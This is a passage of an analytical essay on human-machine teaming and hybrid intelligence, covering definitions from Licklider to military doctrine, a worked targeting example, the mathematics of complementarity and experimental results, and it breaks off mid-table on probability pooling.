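# Human-machine teaming and whether hybrid human and machine intelligence is a coherent concept

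## What human-machine teaming and hybrid intelligence mean

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines do interdependent work towards one goal. A pilot who flies with uncrewed sensor drones works in such a team, and so, on most uses of the term, does a doctor who reads scans with the help of an AI system. Hybrid intelligence is the stronger claim that the people and AI systems in such a team have a joint intelligence greater than that of either alone.

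Human-machine teaming and hybrid intelligence both start from the observation that people and computers are good at different things. People are usually said to handle novelty, ambiguity and context better, while machines handle volume, speed and consistency better. If the strengths of each cover the weaknesses of the other, the combination should do better than either alone. Experiments can settle whether it does, but not, by themselves, whether the combination is also something that decides or acts. Writers on the subject often infer a joint mind from good results without justifying that step.

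### Where the ideas come from

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) took the word "symbiosis" in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology. A fig tree depends on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted a similar interdependence between people and computers, and he distinguished it from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from J. D. North, the operator supplies the initiative, direction, integration and criterion, and the machine only extends his arm or eye. A "humanly extended machine" results when designers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to fill the gaps.

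Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. It showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. In the partnership he proposed, people would set goals, frame hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results, and the computer would do the routine work between decisions. But goals, criteria and judgement are also most of what the operator of a "mechanically extended man" supplies, so the partnership is closer to ordinary tool use than his fig tree analogy suggests. Later writers faced the same difficulty. Licklider also foresaw cases in which man and computer might both find relevant precedents, and the computer might then propose the course that the man's intuition favoured. He noted that analysts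 would find it hard to separate the two contributions in such cases, but he did not pursue the question.

The best-known example of human-machine teaming comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he tried playing with a computer's help. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998; Kasparov consulted the program Fritz 5 and Topalov consulted ChessBase 7.0. A writer in The Independent called the match "utterly futile". Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In 2005 another tournament was open to any combination of people and computers, and two amateurs with three computers won it ahead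 of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine beats a strong player with a machine if the weak player has a better process. Players call such teams centaurs. How they fare against computers playing alone is a separate question.

The armed forces took up both the idea and the story. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide the design of future forces, opens its central chapter with the 2005 tournament. It concludes that the side with the most effective human-machine teams will have the advantage, even if it doesn't have the newest algorithm. Some military writers now speak of "centaur warfighting". The vocabulary has not settled. RUSI (2024), a British defence institute, treats "human-machine collaboration" and "human-machine teaming" as separate terms.

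Civilian researchers meanwhile built a programme around the phrase "hybrid intelligence". *Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues, 2019), by information systems researchers in Germany and Switzerland, proposed it as the most likely division of labour between people and machines in the coming decades. Teams at six Dutch universities then started a ten-year Hybrid Intelligence Centre. In *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* (2020), its principal investigator, Frank van Harmelen, contrasted hybrid intelligence with the "replacement modus" of AI research, the assumption that machines will take over from radiologists, drivers and teachers. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) divided the work into four problems: how to build systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. It describes promoting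 machines "from tools to partners", but also recommends that people see AI systems as "cognitive prostheses". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a partner is separate from the person and a prosthesis is part of them.

Licklider thought the partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years, but that the distant future would belong to machines alone. The Ministry of Defence limited its note to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and warned that its conclusions would no longer hold if machines came to equal the human brain across its full range of abilities. Dellermann and colleagues based their forecast on the view that such machines were still far off. The case for teaming therefore depends on what machines cannot yet do, and lists of such limits go out of date. In 2018 the ministry included images among the data that algorithms handle less well, but acknowledged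 in the same paragraph that machines were increasingly outperforming people at image recognition. A human-machine pair may outperform both of its members at a task one year but no longer do so a few years later.

### Three criteria for hybrid intelligence

Dellermann and colleagues set three conditions for hybrid intelligence. The person and the machine do the task collectively, so that what one does depends on what the other does. Together they achieve results that neither could have achieved alone. The system and each of its members also improve over time, because the members learn from each other. The research centre behind Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence*, which criticises others for defining the term loosely, adopted these conditions but made the first stricter by requiring a "system-level goal", from which the members' sub-goals may differ. By contrast, Dellermann and colleagues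 say that the members' goals are not always aligned, as when people teach an AI adversarial tactics in games. Neither version specifies whether the system-level goal belongs to the officer, the designer or the system itself.

Humans and machines can meet the condition of mutual learning without sharing a goal or producing a joint result, as in the example Dellermann and colleagues chose to illustrate hybrid intelligence. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, learned from the moves of expert players, and professionals later picked up new styles of play from its games. In its matches, though, AlphaGo played against the experts, and no human partner contributed to its moves.

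In Teachable Machine, a user trains a classifier, which is software that sorts inputs into categories, by giving it examples and checking its output. The user and the program work towards one goal, and neither would produce the classifier without the other. But according to *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020), only the program learns anything new, so the system doesn't meet the definition of hybrid intelligence that requires both to learn. The paper objects that this requirement would exclude most systems that use both human and machine intelligence.

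A person and a machine can share a goal without achieving more together than either could alone. For example, a person and a self-driving system can each drive a car, and if they share the work on an easy road, they arrive where either would have arrived alone. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), a study of legal liability, uses driving as a counterexample to definitions that require goals no member could reach alone.

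"Superior" is also ambiguous. Suppose a person sorts 85 of 100 images correctly, a machine sorts 90, and the two together sort 93. The pair has done better than either alone, which is what complementarity means. Akata and colleagues require the pair to achieve a goal that neither could reach alone. The pair meets that requirement if the goal is 93 correct answers, but not if the goal is to sort images. Almost any pair can pass or fail this test, depending on how finely one describes the goal. It is safer to read "superior" as scoring higher on an agreed task.

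### What armed forces mean by teaming

Walker-Munro and Assaad compared several military definitions of human-machine teaming and found no shared one. The UK Ministry of Defence speaks of integrating humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems that "outperform our opponents". *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of research for defence by Patel, Boardman and colleagues, uses the same standard. The Australian Army asks for tactical results that neither machines nor people could achieve alone. According to Walker-Munro and Assaad, the US Department of Defense has no strict definition, and the term appears in descriptions of projects such as one on brain-machine interfaces.

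The British and Australian standards measure different things. A pair that defeats a weak enemy meets the British standard even if the machine alone would have won faster. A pair can also meet the Australian standard, by doing far more than either member could alone, and still lose to a better-equipped opponent. Neither standard requires the members to learn from each other, so a successful military team need not be a hybrid intelligence in Dellermann's sense.

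Walker-Munro and Assaad prefer their own definition, in which human and machine capabilities combine in both directions and work towards an aligned goal. Their test case shows that a shared goal is not enough to make a partnership. An armed drone flies over a foreign country while an operator at home monitors it. Both have the task of finding and engaging lawful targets, yet Walker-Munro and Assaad think "supervision" describes the relationship better than partnership does.

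### An officer, a classifier and a vehicle

Suppose an army officer must decide whether a vehicle parked beside a warehouse is a lawful target. An image-recognition system analyzes drone video and labels the vehicle a "military truck" with a probability of 0.87. The officer also has a patrol report from that morning, and she knows that an aid agency in the district drives old army trucks. Under the law of armed conflict, roughly, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The label describes the vehicle's appearance, but its legal status also depends on its use and the circumstances, so even a perfect classifier would answer only part of the officer's question.

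An agent is a system that has aims and a picture of the world and acts on that picture to serve those aims. The officer fits this description, but the classifier fits it poorly because it turns images into labels and does not act to bring anything about. A decision process is the series of steps that leads from information to one choice, whoever or whatever carries them out. Here it runs from the video and the patrol report to "attack" or "do not attack".

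If the software recommends and the officer decides, the software is a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People also describe such systems by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. If the classifier is connected to a missile launcher and the officer has twenty seconds to press a stop button, she is on the loop, and the attack goes ahead unless she presses it.

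Definitions here have practical consequences. The Ministry of Defence restated in 2018 that it did not operate or plan to develop lethal autonomous systems. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons law, recounts that the ministry had earlier reserved the word "autonomous", in part, for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Under that definition, a launcher that picked its own targets from video would not count as autonomous unless it also understood its commander's intent, so the ministry could field one that lacked this understanding without breaking its promise.

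The UK Government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) places decisions on a sliding scale, from those that people make alone to those that machines make alone. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data and generate recommendations. The scale is useful for planning, but it does not show how much the person's judgement counted. An officer who weighs a machine's label against the patrol report and one who approves every label within two seconds occupy the same place on the scale, and both are in the loop. Walker-Munro and Assaad warn that a human in the loop is no safeguard against failure. In one of their hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed its vehicles as military, and investigators later find that it carried refugees.

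### Four claims under one name

People who say that the officer and the system form a hybrid intelligence may mean that, over many vehicles, the two together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Anyone with a record of cases and their correct answers can check this, but the result doesn't show how the pair decides. For example, a commander could send clear images to the system and blurred ones to the officer. The pair might then make fewer mistakes than either would alone, even though only one of them decided each case.

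They may mean that the pair makes one decision. Information from both members enters a single process, and the resulting choice belongs to neither alone. Such a pair can still perform badly. If a rule averages the machine's accurate estimate with the officer's poor guess, both have contributed to the result, but it may be worse than the machine's estimate alone.

High scores do not establish the bolder claim that the pair is an agent in its own right, with aims and a picture of the world that are not just the officer's. A person reads better with glasses than without, but nobody concludes that the person and the glasses have become a new agent.

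Another claim is that the human in the pair has real control, meaning that her judgement affects whether the attack happens and that she can answer for it. This claim can conflict with the others. If the pair does well mainly because the officer follows the machine, her judgement changes few outcomes. If the pair were an agent with its own aims, she would be one component of it, and her control over the whole would need a separate argument. The UK Government's note concedes that accountability will depend on where and how much a human is in the loop, and raises the question of how far back in the chain of development the blame lies when a fully autonomous system fails.

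### What would make the concept coherent

A concept of hybrid intelligence is coherent only if it is free of contradiction. Someone who wants the machine to be a full partner with its own goals, and also wants people to set all the goals, needs to explain how one system can do both. Licklider avoided this problem by adding a time limit, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

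The concept also needs a way to tell when a hybrid exists. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* tries to provide one using the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a person hidden inside. By the paper's test, the Turk was not a hybrid because its machinery had no intelligence, but it would have been one if any part of the machinery had been intelligent. This test is only as clear as the line between intelligent and unintelligent machinery, and it seems broad enough to include a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Dellermann's learning condition, by contrast, is too narrow. When the army freezes the classifier's software for deployment, the machine stops learning, so the officer and the classifier are no longer a hybrid, even though they classify vehicles together exactly as before.

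The hardest requirement is that the concept explain something that "a person using a tool" does not. Kasparov's lesson from 2005, which attributes the result to the process that joined players and machines, is a weak candidate because it comes from a single tournament and skill with a tool would also account for it. A good carpenter with an ordinary saw outdoes a clumsy one with a fine saw. Failures caused by a poor fit between the members are more promising. Suppose the designers set the classifier to report doubtful vehicles as military because they expect the officer to catch false alarms, while the officer checks lightly because she expects the classifier to be accurate. A wrongful attack could follow even though the classifier worked as designed and the officer had done well on every test she took without it. Investigators would have to study the pair to find the cause, though they could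 do so without supposing that the pair wanted or believed anything.

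## Complementarity: when the pair does better than its members

To measure complementarity, researchers choose a loss, which is a number for how bad each wrong answer is, and average it over many cases to which they know the correct answers. If $L_H$, $L_M$ and $L_P$ are the average losses of the human, the machine and the pair, the pair's loss must be below the smaller of the other two:

$$L_P < \min(L_H, L_M).$$

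Complementarity is often confused with "human augmentation", which is much easier to achieve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses that term when the pair does better than the human alone, whether or not it does better than the machine alone. Software that saves a doctor some mistakes augments her, even if her patients would have had better diagnoses from the software alone. Augmentation is still the sensible measure where law or ethics forbids leaving the decision to a machine.

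Whether the pair does better than the classifier alone can depend on the loss function, which sets how much each kind of error counts. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 vehicles out of 100, calling 8 civilian vehicles military and missing 2 military ones. An officer working with it makes 12 errors, calling 2 civilian vehicles military and missing 10 military ones. If every error counts the same, the pair does worse than the classifier. If calling a civilian vehicle military counts five times as much as missing a military one, the pair does better, with a loss of 20 against the classifier's 42. Most of the studies below count all errors equally, which is more appropriate for sorting bird photographs than for targeting.

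### A hundred vehicles

Suppose the officer and the classifier separately label the same 100 vehicles "military" or "not military". The officer gets 20 wrong and the classifier gets 10 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 75 | 5 |
| Officer wrong | 15 | 5 |

The person and the classifier disagree about 20 of the 100 vehicles. The classifier is right about 15 of those, and the person is right about the other 5. They are both right about 75 vehicles and both wrong about the remaining 5, so the classifier alone scores 90. The pair keeps the 75 answers that both got right, so it must settle more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly to beat the classifier. If it settles all 20 correctly, it scores 95, the highest score possible for any rule that picks one of the two answers.

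Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give a score of about 85, which is augmentation without complementarity. Giving the officer the last word helps only if she is good at telling the disagreements where the classifier is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose she accepts the classifier's label in 12 of the 15 cases where it is right and overrules it in 3 of the 5 where it is wrong. She then settles 15 disagreements correctly, and the pair scores 90, the same as the classifier alone. Each time she wrongly overrules the classifier, she cancels out one good correction, and she has three times as many chances to overrule it wrongly as to correct it.

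The overlap of errors matters as much as their number. If the officer still makes 20 errors but they include all 10 of the classifier's, the classifier is right whenever the two disagree. The ceiling then drops to 90, which is the classifier's own score, so no rule for choosing between their answers can improve on the classifier.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes using the ceiling as the benchmark, at least where the stakes are high. A pair would then have to beat the score it would get by taking the better answer in every case. No rule that selects one of the two answers can do this, so a pair with 94 correct labels would fail even though it beats both its members. The proposal is too strict for most practical purposes, but it brings out a difference between labels and quantities. Two wrong estimates of a quantity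 can have an average that is closer to the truth than either, while two wrong yes-or-no labels have no midpoint. For example, if the officer puts the distance to a vehicle at 90 metres, the rangefinder reads 110 and the truth is 100, the average is correct.

### What the theorems rule out

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out when complementarity is impossible. They divide the cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred images, so that within each kind the human has one loss rate $h$ and the algorithm has one loss rate $a$. They assume that the pair's loss on each kind depends only on these two rates, and that it lies somewhere between them. It follows that the pair's loss on each kind of case is

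$$c = a - w(a - h),$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the human's own judgement receives. If the algorithm is the better member on average, complementarity requires the average of $w(a-h)$ over all cases to be positive. In other words, the human's judgement must carry most weight where the algorithm does worse than she does.

In one example, a doctor and an algorithm each grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two types of patients, in equal numbers.

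| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor | Loss of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar members, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Similar members, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
| Contrasting members, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Contrasting members, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

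The doctor follows the algorithm equally sensibly in both halves of the table, but only the contrasting members achieve complementarity, because each is far better than the other on one type of patient. Sensible weighting also matters, since with the similar members, a doctor who trusts herself where she is weak and the algorithm where it is weak can raise the pair's loss to 0.79, which is worse than either alone.

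Complementarity cannot occur if each member's loss is the same on every kind of case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind, as with the officer who shares all the classifier's errors. It also cannot occur if the human gives her own judgement the same weight in every case, for instance by always splitting the difference. These results assume that the pair's loss lies between its members' losses. That assumption fails for the two distance estimates whose errors cancel, so the results apply more to labels than to quantities.

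A pair can achieve complementarity even if both members do worse on the same cases, such as blurred images, provided the gap between their performance varies enough. But Donahue and colleagues also prove that a pair with complementarity cannot improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. With the contrasting members, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 for the doctor alone to 0.46 for the pair. If the officer is good at recognising aid agencies' trucks and the classifier is poor at it, a pair with a better overall score than hers may still attack more of those trucks than she would alone.

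The doctor in the table gives more weight to whichever member is better on each type of patient. In practice neither member may know which is better, and an obvious remedy is to go by how confident each of them is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this can fail even when both members are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 60 per cent of the cases to which a member gives a 60 per cent probability turn out to be positive. An invented set of 15 vehicles shows the problem.

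| Vehicles | Officer's probability of "military" | Classifier's probability | Actually military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both members are calibrated. The officer gives a probability of 0.6 to five vehicles, three of which are military, and 0.2 to ten, two of which are military. The classifier's counts are the same. If each member calls a vehicle military when its own probability is above one half, each makes 4 errors. A rule that trusts the more confident member makes 6, because whenever the two disagree, the one that gives 0.2 is further from one half, and so more confident, but wrong. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 6 errors.

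The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that never does worse than the weaker member, whatever the cases are like, must in effect always follow the same member. The one exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which the rule can safely follow whatever the other member's probability is. Peng and colleagues think this allows a workable division of labour in which one member decides and the other only corrects obvious mistakes. An officer who has seen the aid agency's markings on a truck could make such a correction.

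This result shows that calibration alone is not enough for a guarantee, but it doesn't show that pairs usually fail. Someone with a record of the truth and of how the two members' answers occur together could classify the 15 vehicles with a single error, by calling a vehicle military exactly when the members disagree. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either such joint data or members whose judgements are independent, which nobody can normally ensure for a person and an algorithm.

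*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), proposes a sharper limit. It claims that no rule that uses the two members' answers and confidence can achieve complementarity if the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold. Shared errors do shrink the room for improvement, as the 100 vehicles show, but the proposed threshold is unreliable. The preprint sets it roughly equal to the members' accuracy, which would allow more accurate members to have more correlated errors, but also says that near-perfect members need a correlation near zero. Its fuller formula gives a threshold of 3.2 for two members who are each right 80 per cent of the time, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. A footnote restricts the formula to members who do little better than guessing.

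### What the experiments found

The largest summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, the pairs did better than the human alone (g = +0.64), which is augmentation, but they fell short of complementarity because they did worse than the better member by a small but statistically clear margin (g = -0.23).

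The average effect, compared with the better member alone, was -0.27 when people chose among set options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks was not, since it rested on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can take over, whereas in most decision tasks both members worked out a complete answer and the person then chose. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each member in advance, too few for a firm result.

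The result depended more strongly on which member was better alone. On average, the pair beat both members when the human was better (an effect of +0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (-0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and participant pool, show the pattern.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
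| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. It may also matter who makes the final decision, which was the human in more than 95 per cent of the systems. This lets a person who is better at the task than the machine reject its mistakes, but it also lets a less capable person override its correct answers. Many designers add explanations of the AI's answer or displays of its confidence to help people judge when to follow it, but neither made a significant difference to the average result.

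The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular pair will perform. The meta-analysis also excludes tasks that one of the members could not attempt alone, so it can't test the claim by Dellermann and colleagues that a hybrid achieves what neither member could.

### Trials with newer models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems in those experiments were classifiers, and that the experiments predate the most capable language models. Better machines could help a pair by giving it more correct answers to work with, or hurt it by leaving the human fewer errors to correct.

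Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and over 420 participants on questions covering knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9 per cent of the time. A deferral rule, which sent each question to the model or to the humans according to how confident each was, reached 69.3 per cent. The humans were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

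The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

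*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models, from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families, on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI systems. Committees of three people were right on 62.5 per cent and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 per cent of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so a deferral rule that always chose the right member would have scored 78.0 per cent. To beat Sonnet, a rule had to choose correctly in just over 55 per cent of the cases where only one member was right, whereas the officer and the classifier needed more than 75 per cent. Yet across 260 combinations of dataset, method and model, the best deferral rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better member.

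The raters' judgement was less useful to the pair when they had help from AI. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time, and committees that had seen a list of Sonnet's candidate answers were right 20.6 per cent of the time. There was a similar fall when Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of them. Overall human accuracy barely changed, because the raters with help did better on questions that the models also got right, so a test of human accuracy alone would not have shown the problem. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the assistance caused the difference.

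Both studies are probably better evidence of how hard it is to realise complementarity than of how much of it exists. Shi and colleagues picked datasets on which both people and models make mistakes, which makes a large potential gain from pairing them more likely, and the human raters were online workers rather than specialists. The studies also share several researchers and methods, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

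In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with advice from a language model that used the output of a standard planning algorithm. Averaged over three scenarios, they did about 10 per cent better than the stronger of two alternatives, which were people using the algorithm without the language model and the language model using it without people. It may have helped that participants could adjust the size of a proposed order instead of just accepting or rejecting it, though the comparison does not separate this from other causes.

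### A second person to break the tie

If people are poor at deciding when to overrule a machine, one remedy is to remove that decision. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a person and a machine decide independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Every outcome therefore has at least one person's approval, and the second person is needed only for the disputed cases.

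Let $p_H$ be the chance that a person is right and $p_M$ the chance that the machine is. If all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)p_M p_H.$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the procedure would be right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for a majority vote among three people. It would also use an average of 1.26 people per case, compared with 2.32 for a vote that stops as soon as two people agree.

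In theory, this pair of people and machine is more accurate than its best member, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six existing datasets on which Berger and colleagues tested it. The datasets covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The procedure was still between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote, and it needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements.

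Correlated errors explain much of the gap between formula and data. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, even after accounting for their accuracy. When the first person wrongly contradicts the machine, the second is therefore likely to make the same mistake, and together they outvote the machine. Berger and colleagues also simulated the second person by recombining judgements that people had made separately. A real tiebreaker who knew that a colleague and a machine disagreed might examine the case more carefully, or might side with the colleague.

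The procedure is still useful where a human must approve each decision, and it lets an organisation choose which errors to avoid. If the army sets the classifier to call a vehicle military only when it is almost certain, most positive labels need the agreement of two officers. This results in fewer attacks on civilian vehicles but more missed targets. The procedure is a good way to improve human decisions, but on this evidence it achieves augmentation, not complementarity.

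### Chess after the centaurs

For a time, human-machine chess was a case of complementarity. In Kasparov's account of the mid-2000s, Hydra, a computer built for chess, was no match for a strong player using an ordinary laptop. People could still see long-term plans that programs missed, and programs caught people's tactical oversights.

In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning world champion, by 4 to 2, and engines are now far stronger than any human player. Correspondence chess, in which the international federation allows engines, is the closest thing to a continuing test of the centaur. Nearly all games between its strongest players now end in draws, as games between strong engines also tend to at slow speeds, so it is hard to tell from the results what the human contributes. If engines are now at least as good as people in every kind of position, the result of Donahue and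 colleagues implies that a person cannot improve on the engine by choosing between its move and her own. She might still help by selecting engines or deciding how to allocate computing time, so the record does not prove that she contributes nothing, but it does not support the belief that a human will keep improving a machine that has overtaken her.

### Complementarity as a standard

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises four objections to using complementarity as the standard for good human-machine work.

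Complementarity has a thin theoretical basis. Researchers can point to differences in what people and machines know and can do, but they lack an account of how the two answers are compared and combined. Complementarity can also be measured only after the fact, because computing it requires the correct answers, which the officer does not have when she must decide. A pair that did better than its members in the past may not do so after a software update or a change in the vehicles on the road.

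Another objection is that the standard is purely relative. A person who is right in 40 cases out of 100 and a machine that is right in 45 achieve complementarity if they reach 50 together, but nobody should rely on them. Average performance can also improve while errors increase for one group of people, and it leaves out factors such as accountability and robustness. Lastly, the standard ignores the size of the gain and the effort required. An improvement of one case in a thousand counts as complementarity, even if it takes hours of expert time.

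Their remedy is to treat complementarity as evidence of reliability instead of as the goal. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI system wants to know whether their joint process is reliable. A record of the pair outperforming each member alone is evidence that it is, as are a well-defined task, tests under realistic conditions, trained users, monitoring and control over updates. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the machine made no errors, no pair could beat it, but a person who always followed it would still be part of a reliable process.

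To account for the cost of interaction, Ferrario and colleagues define a net gain, $\Delta - \lambda c$, where $\Delta$ is the reduction in loss compared with the better member, $c$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is the improvement the institution demands per unit of cost. Suppose a pair makes 3 fewer errors per 100 vehicles than the classifier but takes 50 minutes of an officer's time. If the army demands at least one error avoided for every 10 minutes, $\lambda c$ is 5 errors and the net gain is -2. Another institution could set $\lambda$ lower and call the same pair efficient, so the figure means little unless the institution reports its $\lambda$. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators against requiring complementarity, since developers would then optimise for a relative score and could neglect other aims.

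The remedy deals well with the objections about relative scores and cost, but helps less with the others. A good record gives the officer a reason to trust this way of working in general, but she can't tell from it whether today's label is one of the exceptions. There is still no account of how two answers become one, and no rule for weighing a strong record of complementarity against, say, poor monitoring. The proposal does provide better questions to ask before relying on a pair.

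It also avoids reading too much into success, because a reliable process need not be a mind. If two thermometers have independent errors of the same typical size, the average of their readings has a typical error nearly a third smaller. Random forests, a common method in machine learning, combine the votes of many simple classifiers and often do better than any one of them. Neither case involves a person, a shared goal or even any contact between the members. The officer and the classifier could reach 93 correct labels in the same way, without the officer knowing that the classifier existed, if a clerk compared their lists and applied a rule.

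## One decision from two: combining beliefs, aims and judgements

A clerk who compares the officer's labels with the classifier's and applies a rule may get good answers without merging the two into one reasoner. By the usual standards, a rational reasoner has probabilities that add up and updates them by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. It chooses the option with the highest expected value and does not accept propositions that contradict one another. Even if an officer and a program both meet these standards, a rule that combines the two can violate them.

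In the mathematics of such rules, a machine's belief is the probability it outputs. Its aims are its objective function, the scores its designers assigned to possible outcomes. Neither term implies that the machine has a mind.

### Deferral, pooling and deliberation

Under deferral, each case goes to either the human or the machine, and that member's answer becomes the pair's answer. "The pair decided" therefore describes a division of labour, since only one member produced each answer.

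Even this can go wrong when questions are connected. Suppose the commander refers questions about aid agencies to the officer and questions about enemy forces to the machine. The officer gives a probability of 0.5 that a truck belongs to an aid agency and 0.4 that it belongs to the enemy. The machine's figures are 0.1 and 0.7. Under the commander's rule, the pair gives 0.5 to "aid agency" and 0.7 to "enemy", which adds up to 1.2 although the truck cannot belong to both. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that probabilities can fail to add up whenever a rule gives members more weight on the events they know best. A rule that always follows the same member, which they call an "expert rule" or "dictatorship", avoids the problem.

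Pooling merges the members' probabilities into one. If the officer assigns 0.8 and the machine 0.2, their average is 0.5, a probability that neither assigned. Pooling by itself yields what Dietrich and List call a compromise, which members adopt only when they act for the group, rather than a consensus, which they all adopt as their own opinion.

In deliberation, members exchange evidence and reasons and revise their views, ideally until they agree. If they do, they have made one decision in a stronger sense, because each would now give the same answer and could defend it. This requires both members to be able to revise their views. The officer can change her mind after seeing the machine's output, but a classifier that accepts only images cannot use her patrol report, so only she deliberates.

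### Two probabilities into one

The simplest form of pooling is linear. If $P_O$ and $P_M$ are the officer's and the machine's probabilities and $w$ is the officer's weight, between 0 and 1, the pooled probability of any event $A$ is

$$P(A) = w\,P_O(A) + (1-w)\,P_M(A).$$

Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. It works on the finest possibilities under consideration, which philosophers call worlds, and gives each world $\omega$ the probability

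$$P(\omega) = c\,P_O(\omega)^{w}\,P_M(\omega)^{1-w},$$

where $c$ is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the officer puts the probability that a vehicle is hostile at 0.8, the machine puts it at 0.2, and the two estimates have equal weight. A radio intercept then arrives, and the officer and the machine both use the same likelihood ratio: the intercept is four times more likely if the vehicle is hostile than if it is not. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by four, so the officer's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1 and the machine's from 1:4 to 1:1.

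| | Before the intercept | After the intercept |
|---|---|---|
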